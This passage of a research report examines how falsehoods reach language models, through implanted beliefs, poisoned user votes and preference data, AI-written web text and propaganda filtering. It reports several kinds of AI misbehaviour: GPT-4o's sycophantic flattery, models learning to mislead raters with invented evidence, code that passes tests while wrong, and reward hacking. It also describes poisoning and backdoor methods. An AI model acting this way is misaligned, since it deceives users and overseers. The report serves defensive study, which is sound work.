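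Training on the true statements restored the answers, but its effect on decisions depended on how the falsehoods had been introduced. In one set of models, false statements had replaced every true statement about the capitals. After correction, these models preferred the true capital at least 96.4% of the time when asked directly. In the game, they picked it only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than choosing a card at random, while models that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same correction.

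The corrected models picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, and they answered "true" to the group questions about half the time, whatever the right response was. Before correction, they had still picked the true capital in at least 81% of games. The correction therefore seems to have broken their ability to answer such questions rather than left a false belief in place, though only in models with a history of false training. The finding comes from three runs of one 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a Llama model, correction also damaged the copies that had never learned the falsehoods, so the researchers could not separate the effect of correction from that of the earlier false training.

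Another set of models had been trained on the false and true statements mixed together, as they usually would be in a web crawl. Correction restored the right answer in 98.8% of direct comparisons, and these models still picked the true capital in 82.7% of games. The repair was shallower than these percentages suggest, because the true capital's typical lead over the false one was about 5 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 13 to 17 in models that had never learned the falsehood. If this lead keeps shrinking with later training, the falsehood could return, although the researchers did not test that.

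An earlier experiment also found only partial recovery. *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (2024) took a Llama 2 model trained entirely on corrupted answers and retrained it on correct ones. Its scores recovered substantially on most benchmarks but did not reach those of a model trained only on correct answers.

A chatbot can avoid repeating false claims from its training by looking up reliable information. When Tian and Rizoiu put the distinction between charges and other legal action into the prompt, the models trained on the false posts no longer asserted arson arrests in any of their 12 answers, although some still got the number of charges wrong. Looking up information protects users only when the chatbot finds the right page.

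### From later training to pretraining

All these experiments changed models that had already finished pretraining, and most used a much higher concentration of false text than a web crawl would contain. False documents made up half of the training set in *Believe It or Not* and about 35% of the tokens for the smallest models in the capital game. The 40,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant one claim contain about 20 million tokens, which would be roughly 0.0003% of the final Olmo 3 mix. In pretraining, the false text would also be scattered among true statements on the same subject, and the model would then go through further training, which can weaken planted preferences.

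Slocum and colleagues found that after concentrated training, their models sometimes brought up the implanted claim in answers about distantly related subjects. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this. Some of the spread that researchers see in such experiments may therefore come from a model's tendency to bring up its latest training material.

False text could have deeper effects in pretraining than in later training, because the model is still building its world model and may not yet have one that contradicts the falsehood. In Krestnikov's experiments with models trained from scratch, a consistent false rule was usually as easy to learn as the true one. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, accepted implanted claims at least as readily as smaller ones.

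*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives evidence that overriding what a model has learned is harder than adding to it. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is scored. Models that learn to do this often start to behave badly in other situations. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. The model then passed tests like those in *Believe It or Not*, including debates and challenges.

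If the model had deeply adopted the new attitude, learning to cheat should not have made it behave badly elsewhere. The documents did not prevent this. After learning to cheat, models trained on them scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that were not, whereas telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the misbehaviour. Other documents linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model did not make, and models trained on these documents adopted that way of judging when they learned to cheat. The experiment concerns attitudes more than facts, and Jose and Stastny note that much larger training sets might work.

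By analogy, propaganda about a heavily reported war would have to override many connected facts, and might change what a model says more than how it reasons. A story about an obscure incident or an unknown disease contradicts little that the model has learned, and the model could build on it in later training. There is less evidence from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues planted false comparisons in pretraining data, and the resulting bias affected answers to ordinary questions without any trigger. But they measured which answer the models favoured, and the capital game shows that this can be a poor predictor of a model's later decisions.

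## False feedback from users

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American girl and was supposed to learn from the people it talked to. Hostile users took advantage of this, and when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Microsoft shut Tay down within a day, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack.

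Many of Tay's worst tweets were sentences that users had asked it to repeat. Today's chatbots will often repeat a sentence on request too, and this doesn't affect anyone else's conversation. But if the user also gives the answer a thumbs-up and the developer trains on that vote, the model can change.

### How ratings change a model

The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Other methods train the chatbot directly on the ratings, without a reward model.

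Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, give the formulas for these steps. If training reaches its goal exactly, they combine into a simple rule for any two answers A and B to the same question:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (votes for A / votes for B)ᵏ.

The developer chooses *k*, and a larger *k* gives votes more weight relative to the starting model. Suppose a chatbot gives a false answer 5% of the time and the true one 95% of the time, so the odds of the false answer are 1 to 19. If three-quarters of raters prefer the false answer and *k* is 2, the odds become 9 to 19, and the chatbot gives the false answer 32% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this point but moves in the same direction.

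The rule has no term for whether an answer is true, so someone who knows the answer, someone who guesses and someone who lies each get one vote. The rule also implies that votes cannot promote an answer the model never gives, so a user who wants to spread a falsehood must first get the model to produce it.

Even careful raters can reward wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a small model answer questions about long passages and argue for its choice between two options. Human evaluators had the passage, three minutes per question and a bonus for judging correctly. The researchers then tuned the model with a reward model built from users' votes on a public website for comparing chatbots. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after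 tuning, evaluators accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. Ordinary chatbot users get no such bonus, and may have asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

### What an ordinary user's votes can do

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could deliberately exploit training on user feedback. The attacker can write requests and vote on the answers, but cannot write the answers or edit the training data. They word a request so that the model sometimes gives a false statement and sometimes a true one, then vote for the false one. If the developer trains on these votes, the model may also repeat the falsehood when other people ask ordinary questions.

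The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on a Qwen model of similar size. Each standard training set contained 2,000 rated answers, 10% from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary ratings. The false material covered an invented African animal and fake financial news, such as a 9% fall in the US stock market. A third set of votes favoured code that worked but skipped a security check.

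Hillel and colleagues first gave the attacker direct access to the training data, to find the largest effect that preference tuning could have. They inserted false answers to ordinary questions and marked them as preferred. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, falling from 63.2% to 62.9%.

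An attacker with only requests and votes had much less success on open questions.

| False material | Chosen in multiple choice | Given in answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51% to 65%, depending on the request | No clear effect |
| Fake financial news | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice results are less dramatic than they look. With two options, a model that has no preference picks the false one half the time. The attack raised the rate at which the model chose the false statement about the animal from 5% to 51%, so the votes removed its preference for the truth without creating one for the falsehood. The model did come to favour the fake financial news, but it had already chosen that answer 34% of the time before the attack. The false options also came from the same pool of invented statements as the training examples,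 so familiar wording may have made the model more likely to choose them.

On open questions, which are closer to normal use, the votes had no clear effect for the animal and the financial news, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were false. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does, such as writing careless code, than to introduce a new claim. The rule above implies the same, because before any false feedback a model is much more likely to write insecure code than to mention an animal nobody has heard of.

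The unusual requests probably explain the difference between 93% and almost no effect. The model learned to prefer the false statement when answering those requests, but mostly did not carry that preference over to ordinary questions. This resembles the earlier model that asserted a false claim only when told to pretend.

The training method matters too. These results came from a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. With another common method, which learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. The 11% is far below the 51% to 65% they found with the first method, though they call the effects comparable.

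### More than style

Preference tuning can teach a model facts, even if ordinary users would find this hard to exploit. In the test with direct access to the data, the researchers had invented the animal, so the model could only have learned the false details from the preference data. Developers had expected preference tuning to change a model's tone and caution but not its knowledge, which is partly why they have often treated user ratings as fairly safe training data.

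In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would receive a heart from users. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. When they used it to tune a chatbot, the answers became more cheerful. The most heavily tuned version received 28% more hearts, but it also said "bye" about four times as often as before, sometimes in the middle of a conversation, because users tend to give hearts to friendly farewells.

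Both findings can be right. Ordinary users vote on many different answers, and the popular ones may have little in common except their tone. An attacker's votes all support the same claim, so the model can learn the claim itself. Scattered errors and coherent falsehoods in training text differ in a similar way.

An attacker who can write answers as well as rate them can influence content more directly. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added false preferences to two public datasets, one built from votes on Reddit. The additions favoured replies that mentioned a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative way. In the Reddit dataset, the 3,500 added pairs of replies made up only 1% of the data. A reward model trained on this mixture scored the planted kind of reply above the one Reddit users had favoured in about 90% of cases, compared with 65%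 without the additions. In most of the experiments, a single round of tuning was enough to double how often the chatbot produced such replies.

### From the laboratory to a commercial chatbot

At a large service, one false rating in ten amounts to many false ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million conversations, and 200 false ratings would equal 0.02% of that number.

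Hillel and colleagues found that the number of false ratings mattered more than their share, as with backdoors, so a small share is only partly reassuring. With 100 false ratings about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. But the false ratings were still about 1% of the total, and the test was multiple choice. A company may also train on only a sample of its users' votes. If it used one vote in 100, an attacker would have to cast about 10,000 votes to get 100 into the training data.

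In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyse a simplified model of preference tuning. They prove that an attacker must reverse more ratings when the original data pull more strongly against the attacker's goal. This helps explain why ordinary ratings can give so little protection. Ratings of recipes or poems, however many there are, hardly pull against a false claim about an animal. The paper also cites an earlier proof that an attacker who adds ratings to steer a model's overall behaviour must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset.

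Companies can also filter the votes, but they rarely disclose how. Meta's researchers tried removing ratings that penalised the chatbot for properly refusing a request. This helped only slightly, so they applied no major filtering and kept hostile examples in the data. They relied instead on two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on expert annotators' judgements. These models limit how far users' votes can change the chatbot's behaviour, but neither is designed to catch false claims about obscure subjects. The paper describes an experiment on live users and does not establish that Meta now trains its chatbots this way.

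A simple filter that discards votes on any answer whose wording the user supplied might stop much of the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, although Hillel and colleagues did not test one. They note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine. The false preferences in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments would be harder to filter out because they closely resembled genuine ones. Training the reward model and the chatbot on separate data reduced their effect.

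Checking each dataset separately may miss attacks that work only in combination. Sanderson and colleagues used example conversations from early in post-training to plant a backdoor that made models obey harmful requests. Clean preference tuning seemed to remove it. Corrupting 5% of the reward model's preference data had almost no effect by itself, but the two attacks together made the backdoor work in all but the smallest model. The clean tuning had therefore suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. The experiment did not involve false facts, but biased ratings might similarly revive a falsehood that post-training had seemed to remove.

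### The GPT-4o update

Users' ratings can also make a model less truthful even when nobody is trying to deceive it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

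OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not measure how much the votes alone contributed.

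User votes are a plausible cause of sycophancy in chatbots, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of this bias among raters and proves that it predicts when a reward model will favour agreement over correctness. Tuning the chatbot to score well on that reward model then strengthens its tendency to agree. Collecting more votes does not cancel out a bias that most voters share. The resulting falsehoods differ from propaganda because a sycophantic chatbot may confirm opposite beliefs for two users.

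OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on measures such as thumbs-up votes, which the new training had rewarded. The company collected these measures by trying the update on a small group of users before the release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users in the trial liked it. It has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

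The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to act within days. A false claim about a little-known company or medicine would affect far fewer conversations and could remain in a model much longer before anyone noticed.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can train a model without ratings from users. Sanderson and colleagues explain that the model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them by a fixed rule, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This leaves no outside ratings to falsify. The exception they mention is decentralised training, in which untrusted computers generate some of the answers.

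Automatic checks work for mathematics and much of programming, but most contested facts can't be checked this way. A program can test whether an equation balances, but it can't determine who shelled a town or whether a minister took a bribe. It could compare the model's answer with a stored one, but the result would be only as reliable as the source of the stored answer.

Even in programming, tests catch only the errors they check for. In another experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model earned its reward by writing programs that passed two simple tests. It learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed, and human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely improved. The insecure code in *LLM Hypnosis* might also pass such tests, because it does what the user asked.

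OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and also whether users like them. An AI judge could replace users' votes, but it would miss some of what users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a Gemini model revise answers from real conversations in which the user had pointed out a problem. The model fixed 89% of the problems when given the user's comment and 70% without it. When only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, a stronger AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time.

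These figures are approximate because an AI model also decided whether each problem was fixed, and its decisions on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. The results were similar but less extreme for answers in which the researchers had planted errors. For those answers, the AI's decisions agreed well with the human check, and the judge preferred the corrected answer 54.6% of the time.

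Honest user feedback also needs sorting. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to separate comments that would apply to anyone asking the same question from personal wishes, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe. Only 47.9% of the comments were general. A developer that ignored all user feedback to keep out false votes would also lose the corrections in those general comments.

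## Text written by other AI systems

AI systems now write a large part of the web text that crawlers collect. This could affect later models in three ways that are easy to confuse: their output may become less varied, they may copy earlier models' mistakes, and they may learn falsehoods that people can now deliberately produce at almost no cost. The evidence for each effect is different. Much AI-written text is neither false nor meant to influence anyone.

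### How much of the web AI systems write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

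The AI-written share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was about 30% on .com addresses, compared with 6% on .edu and .gov addresses. Nearly four-fifths of the growth came from sites that few other sites link to, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon, so most of the AI-written text is probably ordinary business writing.

AI text is more common on new web pages than on the web as a whole. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly saved pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) found signs of AI in 10% of all English pages from July 2026,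 and in over a third of those dated after ChatGPT's release. The second figure is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

Pew's 10% and the 33% from Visokay and colleagues describe English pages in the same archive a month apart, and both teams used the same detection program. Part of the difference is that Pew did not correct for the program's errors. A simple correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

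Pew Research Center's description of its method suggests a false-alarm rate of about 1%. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, the program caught about 72% of English text written entirely by AI. Correcting for these rates raises Pew's 10% to about 13%, so most of the gap remains. Pew may have set a stricter threshold, which would miss more AI text. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters.

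Their correction has to be large for some pages. Among pages from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from AI, the program flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language as AI-written. It also caught only 36% of AI text in other languages. All three teams relied on detectors from one company, Pangram, so their results are not fully independent, although Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English.

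### Loss of variety

A model trained on another model's output learns from only a sample of what that model could have written, and the sample may lack rare material. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* how this loss builds up over repeated rounds of training. In this process, called *model collapse*, models first lose rare material and eventually produce output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

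A normal distribution, or bell curve, shows how this works. Draw 100 values from it and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The values lie slightly closer to that mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average 99% of the true variance. Now draw 100 new values from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those alone, and keep repeating. After *t* rounds, the expected variance is 0.99ᵗ of the original, or about 37% after 100 rounds.

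The loss is greatest for rare values. At the start, a value at least three standard deviations from the mean turns up about once in 370 draws. When 37% of the variance is left and the mean is unchanged, a value that far from the mean turns up about once in 1.4 million draws.

Most runs end with less variance than the average, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull the average up. A typical run keeps only about 13% of the original variance after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues use a corrected formula that keeps the expected variance at 100%, but prove that the variance in a single run still shrinks to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than averages, since a developer can't afford to repeat the process many times.

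Shumailov and colleagues also analyse a choice between separate options, which could be true and false answers to a question. Suppose that 90% of the statements on the question are true, and each model learns only from its predecessor's answers. The frequencies drift by chance until one answer disappears, and in 10% of cases the false one is left. If each model matched the frequencies in its training data, the first would give the false answer 10% of the time, and later models would eventually give it always or never.

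### Adding data instead of replacing it

These calculations assume that each round discards the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when the new text is added to the old. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, then had each model write an equally large set of stories to train the next one. Errors on the original kind of text rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the earlier stories.

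Models trained only on synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers enlarged the collection to the same size, so the amount of data alone does not explain the result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset, even if AI wrote it.

The bell curve behaves the same way. If each round adds 100 values to the data and fits the curve to all of them, the expected loss in round *k* is only 1%/*k*², because the newest values make up a shrinking share of the data.

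| Rounds | Expected variance, old values replaced | Expected variance, old values kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models, whose error grows without limit if new data replace the old but stays below a fixed bound if the data accumulate. Some detail can disappear even when all the data are kept. The image models they trained this way on photographs of faces still varied features such as gender but no longer seemed to generate glasses and other accessories.

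Even a small amount of original data can help. When Shumailov and colleagues trained successive versions of a small language model, each on text from the previous version, performance fell only slightly if they kept 10% of the original text. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), however, errors kept building up with 10% fresh data in diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data, but that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable.

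Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites other work arguing that accumulation only delays the decline.

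Schaeffer and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that developers delete their old data, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. The web seems to fit this view, since Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots and text from before 2022 remains available. But that text contains nothing about later events. A model can learn about a minor event in 2026 only from what people and AI systems have written since, and if most of that comes from a few models, details those models left out may be lost.

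Several models may preserve more knowledge than one would. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that diversity among models reduces the loss. But Dolezal and colleagues found that web pages written by AI or with its help are already more uniform than other pages. They scored 33% higher on a measure of similarity in meaning and were much more often positive in tone.

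### Copied errors

AI-written text could also fill the web with mistakes. Dolezal and colleagues surveyed Americans and found that three-quarters believed they were seeing more false information because of AI. To test this, the researchers had a model pick out factual claims from their sample of pages and paid people to check them. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher share of false claims.

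The test could easily have missed a moderate increase. Its 50 fact-checkers had five articles each, for a total of at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month on average over the 33 months. It measured how many claims were false, but not whether the false claims agreed with one another.

That agreement matters for training, as in the earlier example of 17 false statements. If many people ask the same chatbot for a date and publish its answer, they may all publish the same wrong one. Nobody intended to deceive, but a model trained on those pages would be learning from a consistent falsehood. The same number of errors could therefore do more harm when they agree, especially on obscure subjects, where a model's guess may be the only answer online.

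Mistakes can also build on one another. In the language experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, later models began to write text that the first model would never have produced, although most of their output became more predictable.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

A model can learn more from another model's output than what the output states. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. The earlier experiment in which lists of numbers led a model to answer in German relied on it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, have it write lists of numbers, discard any list that contains anything else, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student often starts naming owls as its favourite animal.

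A filter for false statements would remove nothing from the number lists, because they contain no statements. The signal lies partly in how often the teacher uses each number. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) generated random lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in another.

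In the original experiments, the student acquired the trait only if it shared a base model with the teacher. This is probably because training changes two copies of a model in similar ways, so training the student to produce the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher in other respects.

Later work has made this condition less strict. Tang and colleagues varied the starting weights, training text, size and design of their models, and found that some transfer survived each change, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students were more likely to name the animal than any student in the control group, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training text, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026)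 found no transfer in either direction between models from the OLMo and Qwen families.

The effect also depends on the training method. In one test by Feng and colleagues, a student named cats 3% of the time when training adjusted all its weights, and 87% when training adjusted only a very small add-on to them. The second method, called LoRA, is common and takes less computing power, and developers might have expected such a limited change to prevent side effects. Feng and colleagues also found that, with far more data, the effect returns when all the weights are adjusted. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappears under that kind of training.

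Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect can be fragile. One student model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when given the same background instructions as in training, and in 1% when given different ones. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight more training tasks, so it is not limited to lists of numbers. The paper also presents a method for detecting and preventing the transfer without making the model worse at the task.

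A variant called *phantom transfer* is closer to political slant. A teacher model with a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests. Researchers then remove every answer that seems to refer to the country, using an AI judge that has been told what to look for. Student models trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the preference, even when they come from another model family. Feng and colleagues report that the remaining text contains faint hints of the preference, which people and AI judges can often find by reading it.

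Subliminal learning of the original kind is probably a small risk for a model trained from scratch on a web crawl, because the model does not share a base model with most of the systems that wrote the pages. A company that trains a new version of a model on an older version's output has more reason to worry. The experiments mostly concern preferences, and false beliefs about the world might not pass on as easily.

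### Propaganda made cheap

AI systems learn deliberate falsehoods from text in the same way they learn anything else, and models will write such text on request. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models from 2024 and 2025 for propaganda articles on 1,000 subjects. A trained classifier labelled 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. A general instruction not to write propaganda made almost no difference to GPT-4o. Further training reduced the behaviour in Llama, but someone who runs an open model can use a version without that training.

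The classifier looked for a manipulative style and did not check facts, so an article could count as propaganda without containing a falsehood. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which 43.5% of people who read articles by GPT-3, a much older model, agreed with a claim, compared with 24.4% of a control group.

Propagandists can also leave the posting to AI agents, which are models that act with little supervision. On Moltbook, a public forum similar to Reddit, AI agents write the posts and comments. People register the agents and give them instructions. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) examined 673,127 posts by March 2026 and classified 7,012 of them, or 1%, as political propaganda. These made up 42% of all political posts.

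Only 1,402 of almost 94,000 agents had posted any political propaganda, and 50 agents wrote about half of it, roughly 70 posts each. One person can run several agents, so a few people could be responsible for much of it. Some agents repeated nearly the same story. Other agents mostly did not join in, and 69% of the comments under these posts were neither political nor propaganda.

An AI model labelled the posts. Two experts checked 800 of them and mostly agreed with it, but propaganda is so rare here that if the model had wrongly flagged one post in 200, those errors would make up almost half the total. The labels describe rhetoric rather than accuracy, so the 1% doesn't measure falsehood. People can also pose as agents on Moltbook, so it is hard to say how much of the propaganda originated with agents.

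One per cent of a forum adds very little to a crawl, but it is concentrated in some subjects. In a Moltbook community about the Caribbean, the model labelled 77% of posts as political propaganda. Crawlers can presumably collect these public pages, and a few dozen such posts might outnumber everything else written about a little-covered local dispute. The Pravda network already uses machine translation to fill sites in dozens of languages, and agents could add original text that duplicate filters would not catch.

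Some website owners also use machine-written text against AI companies. A tool called Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with random nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched the FineWeb collection for 36 such pages from two Common Crawl snapshots. One page remained after cleaning, and the language filter had classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

### Synthetic data that developers make themselves

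Developers also train models on AI-written text on purpose. One reason, according to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), is that their demand for training data far exceeds the supply of good human writing. Training on AI-written text often improves models. For example, models with fewer than 10 million parameters could write coherent English after training on the simple AI-written children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used.

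The difference from the collapse experiments is that the training text is selected. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems. A new model that learns from all its solutions should not be expected to do better than 60%, unless it favours the most common answer. If a program first removes the wrong solutions, everything left is correct, and the new model can outperform the first. Repeated sampling alone can only lose information about the original data, but the checking program adds information from outside.

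Selection can also reduce variety. In the story experiments, errors rose faster when the models kept more closely to their most likely continuations. A filter that prefers typical answers might have a similar effect. For facts about the world, often no program can supply the missing information, so planted claims usually survive when a model rewrites web pages.

Developers know which model wrote their own synthetic data and what instructions it had, so they can trace a recurring error to its source and regenerate the text. They usually know neither of these things about AI-written pages collected from the web.

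## Filtering propaganda and judging sources

For most contested facts, no program can check a model's answer, and there is no database of validated facts like the one Alber and colleagues used to screen medical answers. Developers can judge the source of a claim instead. They can remove text from known propagandists before training, or try to build a model that gives less weight to unreliable sources.

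### How TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian text

The Latvian company Tilde removed suspected propaganda from the training text of TildeOpen, a base model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. Its developers write in *TildeOpen LLM* that, as far as they know, nobody had filtered state propaganda in this way before.

The developers first blocked web addresses in every language. After examining the 300 most common domains in each one, they combined public blocklists with their own. The lists covered pornography, low-quality sites and disinformation. Blocked sites included the Pravda network, Russian outlets under EU sanctions, and sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. The developers call compliance with these restrictions a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. But the EU measures they cite ban broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content,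 and it is debatable whether that covers training a model on it.

The remaining Russian text contained anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the developers added a second filter for Russian alone. They used a statistical method to sort the documents into 200 groups based on words that tend to occur together. Then they removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, slightly more than all the Macedonian text in the corpus.

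Tilde singled out Russian because of Russia's laws. Since March 2022, people who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and in December 2022 the state widened its ban on what it calls LGBT propaganda. Russian web text on these subjects therefore tends to give only the government's side, whoever publishes it. This bias is a better argument for the filter than the paper's evidence about the Pravda network. The paper repeats the mistaken figure of 3.6 million articles for 2024 and relies on NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, which did not test what models had learned in training.

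Nobody knows how well the filter worked. Tilde does not say how much text it removed by blocking domains, lacked the resources to train a second model without the filters, and did not test the finished model for political bias. It warns that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a suitable test, in which the Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives to 60 models in three languages. But a good score would show that the filter was responsible only if an unfiltered version of the same model did worse.

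### What the filter loses and what it misses

The topic filter removes text because of its subject, regardless of what it claims. A Russian journalist in exile who documents the war uses much the same vocabulary as a state news agency, so the filter would probably remove text from both, as well as fact-checks in Russian. Tilde accepts that with such strict filtering the model may miss some social and cultural nuance, for example from forum discussions.

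Losing accurate text can also make the remaining propaganda more effective. A filter that removes every article about the war may still miss passing mentions of the war in articles about other subjects. When one of those mentions is false, little Russian text is left to contradict it. Training text in other languages can partly make up for this, since Waight and colleagues found that text in one language also affects a model's answers in others.

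Tilde also made a judgement in treating only Russian this strictly. It explains that its text in other languages comes from countries where people can express many points of view. But the corpus includes Serbian, and government-controlled outlets supplied almost 7% of the Latin-script Serbian pages that Li and colleagues examined. Controlled outlets may be less of a problem where independent ones can still challenge them, but the Serbian text differs from the Russian in the degree of this problem, not in kind.

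Somebody also has to compile the lists of bad websites, and governments may object to how they do it. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed a visa ban on Clare Melford, chief executive of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI reported in July 2026 that a federal court had stayed the policy behind the ban. Developers can reduce their dependence on any one rater by combining several. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) combine several raters in an open dataset of website credibility, which they advise people to treat as one signal among many.

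Even a list that everyone accepted would miss copies on other sites. Known government and news sites held only about 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state media. If the same share of the 17 false statements in the earlier example of an obscure question came from known sites, blocking those sites would remove two and leave 15 against the three true ones. A frequency-matching model would still give the false answer 83% of the time, down from 85%.

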